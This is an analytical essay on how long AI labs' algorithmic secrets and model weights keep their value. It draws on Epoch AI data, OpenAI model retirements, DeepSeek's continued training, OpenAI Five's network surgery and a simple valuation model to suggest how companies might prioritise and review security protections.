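An insight whose gain grows with compute is especially valuable to its holder over several generations, but it may also be especially easy to rediscover. Forethought argues that researchers need less "research taste", the judgement of which ideas to pursue, to find larger gains. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a very poor version of it would clearly beat an LSTM. Forethought estimates that the poor version might be 100 times better instead of 1,000. Those multiples are probably too high, but the argument holds with smaller ones. A poor version that kept only a tenth of a 50-fold gain would still be five times better.

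Forethought uses this argument to doubt that governments could hold back algorithmic progress while compute keeps growing, but it applies equally to trade secrets. For example, a technique might give a 4-fold gain today and a 10-fold gain with 100 times the compute, which is a little over three years of growth. A rival's first clumsy version might capture a third of the gain. Today that would be a 1.3-fold improvement, which the rival could easily miss because a poorly tuned learning rate can hide a difference of that size. With 100 times the compute, the same version would give a 3.3-fold improvement, which the rival would almost certainly notice.

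A big gain makes a good idea easier to recognise once somebody has tried it, but somebody still has to think of it. The Chinchilla correction took two years to appear, even though the error it fixed wasted more compute with every larger model. Another laboratory may have found it sooner and not published it.

How long an insight stays exclusive also depends on the holder's lead in compute. If a technique shows a clear benefit only in the largest training runs, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute can't easily test it. At the usual rate of growth, that rival would need about 19 months to reach the leader's current scale. The holder might stay ahead of smaller companies on this technique for that long, but not ahead of a competitor with equally large clusters.

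The rapid rediscovery of o1's method fits Forethought's argument, since the gain was large and probably depends on scale. But OpenAI had also announced that the approach worked, so we can't tell from this case how much the size of the gain and the announcement each contributed to the rapid rediscovery.

### Small improvements that nobody can see

Small improvements are much harder to rediscover by experiment than large ones, because the results of repeated training runs vary by chance. If identical runs have a standard deviation of σ and a change improves the average by δ, a researcher needs about 8 × (σ/δ)² runs of each version for the difference to reach two standard errors. One run of each is enough when δ is four times σ, but the researcher needs 128 of each when δ is a quarter of σ. A rival has little reason to do that many runs to test a change it doesn't know is worthwhile.

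A secret like this may last for years, but it isn't worth much alone. Twenty independent improvements of 1% each combine to give a 1.22-fold gain, about as much as training compute grows in seven weeks. A rival probably has its own collection of small improvements, which may give it a similar gain even if the two collections share no techniques. To keep an advantage, a laboratory needs a better collection than its rivals, and a single departing engineer may know much of that collection.

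Automated experiments could also shorten the life of small secrets. A company that can afford to run larger versions of the search Karpathy's AI agent ran could find many of its rivals' tricks without first knowing they existed.

Some large improvements, such as a much better method for selecting data or checking answers, might raise a model's scores without users being able to tell why. Rivals would know that the laboratory had found something, but not whether to look for it in the data, the architecture or the training. Such a method could stay exclusive much longer than o1's did, unless its gain grew so quickly with compute that rivals came across it in their own experiments.

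Outsiders can't tell from the public record how common these long-lived secrets are. They can tell how long o1's method stayed exclusive because a rival reproduced it and published the result, but a technique that a laboratory has kept to itself since 2022 wouldn't appear in the evidence. The known cases therefore understate how long insights stay exclusive, by an amount that only the closed laboratories could estimate.

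## How long model weights keep their value

Unlike secret techniques, most models have public release and retirement dates. Those dates help to test the other half of the claim, that weights lose their value when a better model replaces them. Newer models overtake older ones within months, but developers keep selling the older models for much longer and often build the next model from the same weights.

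### Time at the top

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has measured how long each top-scoring model kept its lead. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Seventeen models took the lead between then and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

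These figures make weights seem to age faster than they do, because Epoch counts any increase in the score as a change of leader. GPT-5's lead ended after 61 days, when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro. GPT-5 Pro scored 150.5 against GPT-5's 150.0, although the uncertainty on each score is several points. OpenAI also made both models, as it did when o1 replaced o1-mini and when GPT-5 replaced o3-pro. Together, o1-mini and o1 kept the company in the lead for 194 days.

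For someone who has stolen a model's weights, when an equally good model becomes free to download may matter more than when the stolen model loses the lead. By April 2026, eight and a half months after GPT-5's release, anyone could download the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.4. That was longer than the average lag of about four months that Epoch AI has found since January 2026. Two models with the same overall score can still differ a lot on particular tasks, so stolen GPT-5 weights might have kept some advantage.

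### How long developers keep an overtaken model

Developers usually keep selling a model long after it has lost the lead. The table compares how long five OpenAI models led Epoch's index with how long OpenAI offers them through its API, which lets outside programmers connect their software to its models. The retirement dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and o1, o3-pro and GPT-5 are due to be retired in October and December 2026.

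| Model | Days in the lead | Months from release to API retirement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 352 | 36 |
| o1-mini | 96 | 13 |
| o1 | 98 | 22 |
| o3-pro | 58 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 16 |

GPT-5 will be available for about eight times as long as it was the leading model. A second version of GPT-4, released in June 2023, is due to stay in the API until 23 October 2026, more than two and a half years after Claude 3 Opus overtook the original.

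Models leave consumer products sooner. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after releasing it, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. It plans to remove GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, from ChatGPT and from subscription access to its coding agent, Codex, on 14 October. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reports that programmers will still be able to use the model through the API.

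A retirement date reflects a business decision about which models are worth running, so it is a poor measure of whether the weights are still useful. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, brought it back after complaints, and removed it again in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explains that it restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. The last version of GPT-4o on Epoch's index scores about 129, 21 points below GPT-5.

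OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from the API much sooner, in July 2025, less than five months after its release, and recommended GPT-4.1 instead. The weights' capabilities did not change in either case. OpenAI also offers some customers dedicated capacity for a model after its official shutdown date, which it could not do if it deleted the weights.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

An overtaken model can still do everything it did at release, but its owner can no longer charge as much for it. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other scores, the yearly decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

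Suppose a company pays $1,000 for a batch of work when a model first becomes able to do it. A year later, work of the same measured quality would cost $111 at the slowest of those rates, $25 at the rate for the science questions, and just over $1 at the fastest. Epoch AI's data cover April 2023 to March 2025, and the fastest declines came late in that period, so they may not have continued. A cheaper model with the same benchmark score may also be worse at a customer's own tasks.

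The owner of an old model can benefit from some of this decline, because cheaper chips and better serving software reduce the cost of running any model, including GPT-4. But much of the competition comes from smaller new models that reach the same score with less computation, and a developer can't give an old model that advantage without changing its weights. Some customers will keep paying for the old model because they have tested their software with it and switching takes work. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, so customers have time to switch.

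### One base, several models

Developers often build one set of weights from another, although the claim also assumes that nothing passes between them. The simplest way to do this is continued training, in which the developer starts from the finished weights instead of random numbers and trains on new text, new tasks or longer inputs. The network keeps most of what it has learned unless the new training is so narrow that it overwrites the old.

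DeepSeek built several releases this way. It published the V3 base in December 2024 and was still developing models from it a year later. Epoch's estimates of compute and capability show how much it got from that base:

| Release | Date | Estimated training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, updated | March 2025 | 3.3 | 137.1 |
| R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142.0 |
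| V3.1 | August 2025 | 3.6 | 138.8 |
| V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 4.2 | 144.9 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.6 |
| V4-Pro (new base) | April 2026 | 9.7 | 149.7 |

Between March and December 2025, the score rose by 9.6 points, while estimated compute rose by only 27%. During that period, DeepSeek replaced part of the attention mechanism without restarting training from scratch. V4-Pro then used more than twice as much compute as V3.2 but scored only 3.1 points higher, a difference well within the uncertainty.

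That comparison is partly unfair to the new base, because much of the rise during 2025 came from teaching the model to reason at length, which DeepSeek could do only once and which makes each answer more expensive to produce. V4 was also meant to be cheaper to run on long inputs, which the index doesn't measure. Still, the V3 weights were the starting point for a much better model a year later. Anyone could download them, but most of the improvement depended on training methods that DeepSeek applied afterwards, so a rival without similar methods would have got much less out of them.

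Closed companies rarely disclose which of their products share a base model. OpenAI released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Codex, 5.4 and 5.5 within nine months, which would be easier if several of them shared a base. But release dates can't establish that, and outside reports of a shared base need confirmation from the company.

### Growing a network and copying its behaviour

A developer can also enlarge a network before training it further. To turn a dense Transformer into a mixture of experts, the developer takes the feed-forward network in a layer, which processes each token separately, and makes several copies of it. Each copy becomes an expert, and a new component called a router chooses the experts for each token. If the router gives the chosen experts shares g₁, g₂ and so on, the layer's output is

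g₁ · F(x) + g₂ · F(x) + … = F(x)

because the experts all start as the same function F and the shares add up to one. The enlarged model therefore begins with exactly the abilities of the old one. The router sends different tokens to different experts, so their weights drift apart as training continues. The drawback is that the experts start out identical and may remain more alike than experts trained from scratch.

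Both methods require the new network to resemble the old one. Distillation, which Huang and colleagues used on o1, trains a successor on the old model's outputs. The two networks can differ because only the old model's behaviour passes to the new one. The owner of the weights has more to train on than an outsider with an ordinary account, who usually sees only the words the model produced. The owner can also record the probability the model gave to every possible next token, as well as any hidden reasoning, and can use the old model to grade or clean training data for its successor.

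One likely reason developers still train new base models is that reusing old weights soon saves little compute. Suppose a laboratory's recipe becomes 3 times as efficient in a year, in line with the estimate from Ho and colleagues, and its training compute grows 4.2-fold. It could then reproduce last year's base model with a third of the original compute, which is 1/(3 × 4.2), or 8%, of its new compute budget. Reusing the old weights can't save more than that. The same reasoning gives a maximum saving of 28% after six months and 0.6% after two years. Few developers would accept an old tokenizer or layer layout for such a small saving.

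A laboratory whose budget isn't growing has more reason to keep building on an old base, because doing so would save it up to 33% after one year and 11% after two.

### Surgery on OpenAI Five

The most thorough public comparison between carrying weights forward and training from scratch comes from work on Dota 2, a video game played between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five to play the game. The network learned by playing against current and past versions of itself. It trained from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, and nine days before the end it beat the reigning world champions by two games to none.

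The task kept changing during those ten months because the game's publisher released new versions and the team gradually gave the network more information and more of the game's items and actions. Training from scratch after each change would have taken too long. For example, the team switched to a new version of the game eight days before the championship match. So they developed methods, which they called surgery, for fitting the old weights to the new task.

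The basic idea was to enlarge the network without changing its output. Suppose two successive layers calculate

y = W₁x + b₁ and z = W₂y + b₂

and the team wants to add units to y. They fill the new rows of W₁ and b₁ with random numbers and the new columns of W₂ with zeros. The new units are then active, but the next layer multiplies their signals by zero, so z stays the same. As training continues, the zeros change wherever the new units turn out to be useful. The same trick works for new inputs, such as a timer showing when certain creatures will appear.

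The team doubled the width of the network's main component, an LSTM, which feeds its own output back into itself, and the total number of weights grew from about 44 million to 157 million. Setting the new weights to zero would not have worked here, because the new units would all have stayed identical. Ordinary random numbers would have disrupted the old units, so the team used small random numbers, choosing the largest that didn't noticeably weaken the network's play.

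Changes to the available actions had to be introduced more gradually. When the team gave the network control of "buyback", which lets a player pay to return to the game after dying, it used the action badly at first. Both sides in the practice games then adapted to teammates and opponents who wasted their money, and the overall standard of play fell. The team solved this by allowing the new action in a small share of games and slowly raising the share to 100%.

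The team carried out more than 20 successful operations and many unsuccessful ones. Surgery could add parts but usually couldn't remove them, so the network accumulated leftovers, including a group of 128 numbers from an abandoned experiment. While investigating a failed operation, a team member set all 128 to zero. The altered network beat the original in about 55% of games, an improvement that training had never produced.

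### Starting again with the final recipe

After the championship, the team trained a second network from scratch. This run, called Rerun, used the final version of the game, the final network design and a simpler schedule of settings based on what the team had learned.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training period | 10 months | 2 months |
| Compute, in petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 by the championship match | 150 ± 5 |
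| Compute in FLOP | about 6.7 × 10²² | about 1.3 × 10²² |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

Rerun used about a fifth of OpenAI Five's compute and was still improving when the team stopped training it. OpenAI Five had plateaued at a lower skill level, which suggests that carrying its weights through so many changes did lasting harm to its performance.

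Berner and colleagues nevertheless defend surgery. If they had restarted after each of 20 major changes and trained for two months every time, the project would have taken 40 months. By the same arithmetic, it would have used about 3,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, four times the actual figure. They admit the comparison is naive, because they would have made fewer changes if each had required a restart. Surgery also gave them a strong player to test each new feature on. Some features matter only in expert play, so a beginner network could not have shown whether they helped.

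Rerun's low compute total depended on earlier work. The 150 petaflop/s-days cover only the second run, but the team needed the first run to learn which settings and inputs to use. The totals for both runs also leave out the compute used to play the practice games, and the calculations they cover account for only about 30% of the money spent on training. Part of the saving came from skipping outdated versions of the game, which OpenAI Five had spent months learning.

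The final recipe was not quite complete either. When the researchers tried to reproduce the result with every item available from the beginning, one item, a powerful sword called Divine Rapier, made training steadily worse. A player who dies drops the sword, and an opponent can pick it up. The original training run had introduced the sword only after OpenAI Five's five players had learned to value the team's success as much as their own, and the researchers suspect that this order prevented the problem. Training recovered when they banned the sword. An outsider with the final code but no knowledge of this history would have had to work out the cause alone.

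### From Dota 2 to language models

OpenAI Five shows that developers can carry weights through large changes to a network and its task. The second run shows that a team that already knows how to train the system can replace those weights using much less compute. But this evidence comes from one pair of runs on one game, with a network of about 159 million weights, and the largest language-model runs use thousands of times more compute.

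Dota 2 also differs from language modelling in ways that affect how hard it is to start again. The system generated its own practice games and used each one about once, so almost everything it had learned from them existed only in its weights. A language-model developer keeps its text, tasks and checkers, and can use them to train the next base model. But Rerun only had to match an existing player at a fixed game, whereas a new language model has to beat its predecessor, usually with a much larger budget.

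The fivefold saving is roughly similar to what we would expect for language models. If training recipes become 3 to 6 times more efficient each year, a laboratory could reproduce a ten-month-old model with roughly 2.5 to 4.5 times less compute. The similarity may be a coincidence, because efficiency gains in language models come mostly from better methods, not from avoiding obsolete versions of a game.

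It is harder to check whether surgery permanently reduces a model's performance. DeepSeek kept the V3 weights through a change of attention mechanism and still got a much better model, with no sign that it would stop improving early, but it made far fewer changes than the Dota team did. To measure any lasting effect, a developer would have to train a second model from scratch with V3.2's final recipe and compare the two. No developer has published such a comparison for a large language model, though the closed laboratories may have made one when deciding whether to train a new base model.

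## Comparing secrets and weights as assets to protect

A company can't give its strongest protection to every file and idea, because security costs money and slows people down. Writers on AI security disagree about what a company should protect first. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who the thief is and how soon one stolen copy of a model could be a disaster.

### Four positions

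Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that stolen weights and stolen insights are valuable for different reasons. A thief can run stolen weights immediately and adapt them without doing any research. A stolen insight doesn't provide a working model, but it gives the thief what they call a "generative advantage" because it can improve one model after another, as early knowledge of RLHF would have done.

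An organisation needs chips, data and engineers to make full use of a training recipe. A thief without them could still sell the recipe to someone better equipped, or use it to fill one gap. A finished model is useful to a wider range of thieves.

The RAND study has separate five-level security scales for weights and insights, but it doesn't say which asset deserves more protection. It says a company that thinks thieves are more likely to target its weights might reasonably aim for level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

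Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the relative importance of secrets and weights would change over time. He wrote that stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe would do little for China. Weights would matter most once a model could do AI research by itself, because a thief could then use one stolen copy to develop better models and wipe out the owner's lead. He wanted companies to start building weight security early because it takes years. But he thought they should protect their secrets immediately, because researchers were already developing the methods that later systems would need. He estimated that those secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute to a rival.

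Aschenbrenner named reinforcement learning as a likely source of the next breakthrough and expected a few American laboratories to pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked. OpenAI announced o1 a few months later, and 132 days after that, DeepSeek published a method for training a similar model. He was right about the direction of research, but the secret didn't last long, and nobody has shown that theft was the reason. Other secrets from that period may have leaked or may still be safe, and the public record wouldn't show either.

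Miles Brundage, formerly at OpenAI, would concentrate on protecting weights, he writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He suspects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would be too burdensome, because people can remember them and pass them on in a sentence or two. If a company restricts who may see its research, fewer people can work on each problem. A company that lost half its research speed this way, or whose staff left for a competitor, could not keep up. He does think some secrets are worth protecting "for at least some period of time".

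In his view, weights are easier to guard than secrets because hardly anyone needs to copy the file. Even researchers can usually work with a model through controlled software. The file is also slow to copy because a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. If a data centre limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, copying the file would take 23 days, while a 200-character description of a technique would get out in a fraction of a millisecond.

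In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar point about size when he spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (transcript of CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He was asking for more government help against industrial espionage and didn't explain the figure. A secret could be worth that much without lasting long. If a technique makes training 1.2 times as efficient, using it in a single $500 million run saves $100 million, because the same result would otherwise have cost $600 million.

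Aschenbrenner had already answered the objection that security slows research. He wrote that a company that slows down alone may lose to its competitors, but that the country is better off if all its labs work at 90% of full speed and keep their secrets than if they work at full speed and lose them all.

This comparison leaves out the rival's own research. Suppose security stops every leak but slows the yearly improvement in the leader's methods from threefold to 2.7-fold. After a year, the leader is 2.7 times as efficient as a rival that discovers nothing, but only 1.35 times as efficient as one whose own methods improve twofold. If the rival's methods also improve 2.7-fold, the leader gains no lead from the security. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore strongest against rivals whose own research is weak, and the best Chinese laboratories no longer fit that description.

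### A simple model of what a secret is worth

None of the four covers how long a secret has to last to be worth protecting. A simple model helps, although its numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose a laboratory has a technique with a compute-equivalent gain of m and spends B on a training run. Without the technique, the same result would cost m · B, so the technique saves (m − 1) · B. The training budget grows by a factor of g with each model generation. Let s be the chance, from one generation to the next, that the technique still works and rivals still don't have it. Counting the current generation as t = 0, the expected saving in generation t is

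(m − 1) · B · (g · s)^t

Amodei writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that companies often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and very occasionally 10-fold. The table uses the 1.2-fold gain, a first budget of $100 million and a growth factor of 2.5.

| Generation | Training budget | Saving if the secret survives | Expected saving, s = 0.5 | Expected saving, s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
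| 0 | $100M | $20M | $20M | $20M |
| 1 | $250M | $50M | $25M | $15M |
| 2 | $625M | $125M | $31.3M | $11.3M |
| 3 | $1,563M | $313M | $39.1M | $8.4M |
| Total | | | about $115M | about $55M |

The expected saving grows from one generation to the next when g · s is above 1, which here requires s to be above 0.4. A secret with a 50% chance of surviving each generation meets this condition.

Savings vary widely around the average. With s at 0.5, half of these secrets save $20 million each in the first generation and are worth nothing after it. One in eight lasts through all four generations and saves $508 million. This eighth of the secrets accounts for 55% of the expected total savings.

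The model also gives a reason to doubt that an insight's advantage compounds. The expected saving in dollars rises only because the budgets do. As a share of the budget, it falls from 20% to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. So a rival without the secret is, on average, at a smaller relative disadvantage each time. The relative advantage can grow only if the gain grows with scale or the technique helps the laboratory discover others.

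Laboratories usually reinvest the money they save through efficiency gains, and Amodei writes that all of it goes into training smarter models. The dollar figures are therefore best understood as the extra amount a rival would have to spend to match the owner's model.

### How fast do training budgets grow?

The results depend heavily on g, and published estimates vary. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the cost of training leading models is rising 3.5-fold a year and their training compute fivefold. The cost figure is the right one for this model, which measures savings in dollars. An older analysis, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1).

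Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's database to chart the most expensive training run so far at each date. The record cost rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026, or about twofold a year. A record can stand for a long time and then jump, so this rate is a rougher guide than a trend fitted to many models.

Growth in cost may also slow. Part of it came from longer training runs, whose duration has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and that leading developers will reach this limit around 2027. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, annual growth in cost falls from 3.5-fold to 2.5-fold, the value in the example.

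The chip supply could set a tighter limit. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar is growing 1.49-fold. If the largest training runs could grow only as fast as the chip supply, spending on them would rise about 1.7-fold a year.

The next table assumes one model generation a year and keeps the other values from the example.

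| Basis for the growth rate | Growth per generation | Lowest s at which savings don't shrink | Four-generation total, s = 0.5 | Four-generation total, s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's current trend | 3.5 | 0.29 | $223M | $86M |
| Cottier and colleagues | 2.4 | 0.42 | $107M | $52M |
| Poleg's chart | 2.0 | 0.50 | $80M | $44M |
| Growth limited by chip supply | 1.7 | 0.59 | $64M | $38M |

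At the current rate of growth, a secret needs a 29% chance of surviving each year for its expected saving to keep rising. If growth slows to the rate of the chip supply, it needs a 59% chance. Many secrets that appear to be gaining value in 2026 would then start to lose value, even if rivals took just as long to discover them.

### Changing the other assumptions

Every row below starts from the original example, with a growth factor of 2.5 and s at 0.5, and changes only what it mentions.

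| Change | Total over four generations |
|---|---|
| None | $115M |
| The gain rises with scale, from 1.2 to 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 | $218M |
| The gain falls with scale, from 1.2 to 1.15, 1.1 and 1.05 | $64M |
| Overlap with other techniques cuts the gain to 1.13 | $75M |
| The budget stays at $100 million | $38M |
| The user has a tenth of the budget | $12M |
| The gain is 2, but s is only 0.2 | $188M |

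A gain that rises with scale nearly doubles the total, but rivals are also more likely to find a larger effect. If that lowered s to 0.3, the total would be $86 million, less than the total for a constant gain with s at 0.5. The overlap figure assumes that the technique keeps 67% of its gain on a logarithmic scale, as the combined changes since the LSTM did.

The last row may be the most useful for a security team. A twofold gain that will probably be common knowledge within a year is worth more than a 1.2-fold gain that lasts much longer, so a company that ranked its secrets only by how long they will probably last would put these two in the wrong order.

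The model understates the value of some secrets because it counts only the final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final training runs account for a minority of the compute that companies spend on research and development. A technique that also makes experiments cheaper saves money on the rest of that compute.

For a thief trying to catch up, s has a different meaning. The value of a stolen technique depends on whether the thief would otherwise still lack it. A slow rival might benefit for years from stealing a method that all the leading laboratories already know, provided none of them publishes it.

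The dollar value can also understate what a secret is worth to a thief who can't buy enough chips. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, openly calls the embargo on advanced chips his company's main constraint. A 1.2-fold gain is equivalent to having 20% more chips, which a company under an embargo may be unable to buy at the normal price.

### Weights on the same scale

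Stolen weights are worth most on the day of the theft. One way to value them is by the cost of training an equally good model from scratch. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, in line with the estimate from Ho and colleagues, and chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, that cost falls about 4.5-fold a year. A model that originally cost $100 million to train could then be matched a year later for about $22 million.

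| Years from now | Cost of replacing the model | Expected saving from the secret that year, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100M | $20M |
| 1 | $22M | $25M |
| 2 | $5M | $31M |
| 3 | $1M | $39M |

The second column shows what the weights would be worth to someone who stole them in that year, so its entries shouldn't be added together. Someone who steals the weights now saves $100 million once. Someone who gets the secret now, with the same budget and the same chance of keeping it useful, expects to save $115 million over four generations. If s is 0.3 or budgets stop growing, the weights are worth more.

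One ordinary secret isn't clearly worth more than one model, but a leading laboratory has many secrets. Six independent 1.2-fold gains multiply to about threefold, so matching the laboratory's $100 million training run without them would cost about $300 million. A thief who had them would save $200 million on the first such run. Stealing the laboratory's whole recipe could therefore easily be worth more than stealing its latest model to a thief able to use it. The model would be worth more to a criminal gang with a few rented chips.

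Replacement cost also doesn't include the harm a thief could do. A model that can help someone break into computer networks doesn't lose this ability when its owner releases a better one. The theft stops mattering only when equally capable models are freely available or defenders have fixed the weaknesses the stolen model can exploit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, somewhat longer than the general lag, and a thief could do a lot of damage in that time.

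In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the thief steals an AI researcher, a model that can discover new techniques by itself. This would give the thief both an immediate capability and the generative advantage that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute to insights, though the thief would still need enough chips to run the experiments. The case for guarding secrets more closely than weights therefore gets weaker as models take over more of the research.

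### Sorting insights by their two lives

A company can sort its insights by how long they are likely to keep improving models and how long rivals are likely to go without them.

| Technical life | Exclusive life | Example | Value of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Long | A closed laboratory's unpublished procedure for choosing training data | High for years |
| Long | Short | The reinforcement-learning method behind o1 | High at first, then little |
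| Short | Long | A learning-rate schedule that suits only one closed model | Low |
| Short | Short | The pair of attention designs in DeepSeek-V4 | Very low |

The data procedure is hypothetical, because outsiders can't identify a secret that is still secret. It is plausible because public methods for choosing mixtures have stayed useful for several years, and users of a model can't see how its developer chose the data. *Situational Awareness* compares AI labs with quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to trade. People in the business told Aschenbrenner that an hour's conversation could give away a firm's entire advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. This evidence is second-hand, and trading firms, unlike AI developers, don't sell a product that rivals can study.

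Protecting a secret like o1's method matters most before the product launches, because afterwards rivals know where to look. Once a rival publishes the method, strict rules on discussing it slow down only the company's own staff.

A learning-rate schedule could stay private for a decade just because nobody else has a use for it. A company that measured its security by how few secrets leaked would count this as a success. DeepSeek published its two attention designs with V4 in 2026 and replaced them in V4.1-Flash the same year, so keeping them secret would have gained it little.

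The groups aren't fixed. A procedure moves from the first row to the second as soon as a rival publishes something equivalent, and a new chip or a change of architecture can make an insight technically obsolete just as suddenly.

### Reviewing secrets by age

If s is 0.5, only 12 or 13 of every 100 secrets from three generations ago are still both useful and exclusive. A company that never revises its classifications would still restrict the other 87 or so in the same way. It would do better to give each classification a review date and, at each new model generation, check whether the technique still helps and whether anyone has published it.

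Google DeepMind's six-month delay for some papers works in a similar way. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, the company blocks other papers indefinitely, including ones with sensitive information about its Gemini models. But it also blocks papers that compare Gemini unfavourably with its competitors, so the blocked papers don't all contain durable technical secrets.

A reviewer shouldn't release a technique just because the company has stopped using it, since a method the company replaced last year may still be better than anything a rival two years behind has. A much better reason to lift the restrictions is that someone else has published the technique, because secrecy then protects at most the details of the company's own version.

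The protection of weights also needs review, but on a different schedule. Weights need the strongest protection from before release until other developers offer something comparable. After that, a company could relax some controls on an ordinary model. It should keep those controls for a model with dangerous abilities that aren't yet widely available, and for old weights that reveal techniques still in use.

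### Procedures and experimental records

A company should generally guard the procedure for finding settings more closely than the settings, because the procedure usually stays useful longer. Experimental records deserve similar care because they show what doesn't work, and that knowledge is part of what makes an insight valuable, according to the workshop notes behind the RAND study.

The difference between settings and procedures also lets researchers share results without sharing everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a hypothetical researcher, Dr Chen, who needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to different data so she can decide which data to collect. With no restrictions, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the recipe's owners send her only a summary of how its efficiency varies with the data.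 She can still do her job, and anyone who breaks into her account gets the summary but not the recipe.

This causes little trouble as long as the summary answers Dr Chen's question. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrator, two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it to her building on a storage device. If she has a follow-up question, they have to do it all again. Such rules reduce the usefulness of experimental records the most, because researchers often learn from these records by browsing results they didn't know to ask for.

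The experts in the RAND study mostly agreed that defending against the most capable attackers required strong, expensive measures. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost for a particular company. Sorting insights by how long they are expected to last doesn't settle that disagreement, but it reduces the number that might need such expensive protection.

### One theft or continuing access

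Suppose a laboratory discovers 10 insights in each generation, and half of the insights that still give an advantage stop doing so by the next generation. A thief who copies one generation's 10 insights has 5 useful ones a generation later, then 2.5, then 1.25. A thief who keeps access and copies each generation's new insights has 10, then 15, 17.5 and 18.75, approaching a limit of 20. After three generations, the second thief has 15 times as many useful insights as the first.

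A laboratory regains its lead over a one-time thief as long as its research continues. Within 18 months, a complete stolen recipe might need 3 to 15 times as much compute as the laboratory's current one to reach the same performance. But someone with continuing access stays nearly up to date and also sees how the laboratory fixes its mistakes.

Cold War espionage provides some evidence that a steady flow of secrets can help the country that steals them. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) compared information from East German informants in the West with productivity in different industries between 1970 and 1989. They estimate that without this espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. According to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022), a one-standard-deviation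 increase in the flow of information narrowed the productivity gap by 7.3 percentage points.

The Soviet Union had more trouble using what it stole. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) says that stolen technology often led it into technical dead ends instead of lasting progress. Glitz and Meyersson found especially large gains in industries closer to the West German technological frontier, which fits the RAND study's point that a thief needs the ability to use an insight. But 1970s factories are only loosely comparable to AI laboratories, and a study of a continuing flow of stolen technology can't show how quickly a single theft would have lost its value.

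This makes finding and removing a spy at least as important as preventing the first leak. The RAND study's level 3 includes software that raises an alert when information passes between two research groups for the first time. At level 4, the company puts a hidden mark in each recipient's copy so that it can trace a leak. It also requires staff to take holidays, because irregularities may come to light while the person responsible is away. These measures may not stop an employee from remembering one good idea, but they make it harder to keep passing on new ones.

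### Nobody knows in advance which insights will last

There are good reasons to doubt that a company can tell a durable insight from a temporary one, which all this advice assumes it can do. Google published the transformer within a year of inventing it. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a DeepMind researcher who told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Conversely, a laboratory could have classified HybridNorm as a breakthrough after a successful test at 1.2 billion weights, then seen it fail at 3 billion.

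The model's uneven outcomes make this problem worse. More than half of the expected value comes from the one secret in eight that survives every generation, so overlooking that secret leaves most of the value unprotected. Glitz and Meyersson also found that relatively few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the benefit from East German espionage.

A company can give every promising result inexpensive protection for a limited time and decide again when it has more evidence, so it doesn't have to predict at the outset how long an insight will stay valuable. By the next model generation, it will have measured the gain at a larger scale and seen whether rivals have found the same thing. It can then keep the strictest measures for the few insights that still look valuable. This approach makes sense because a company can publish a technique later but can't make it secret again.

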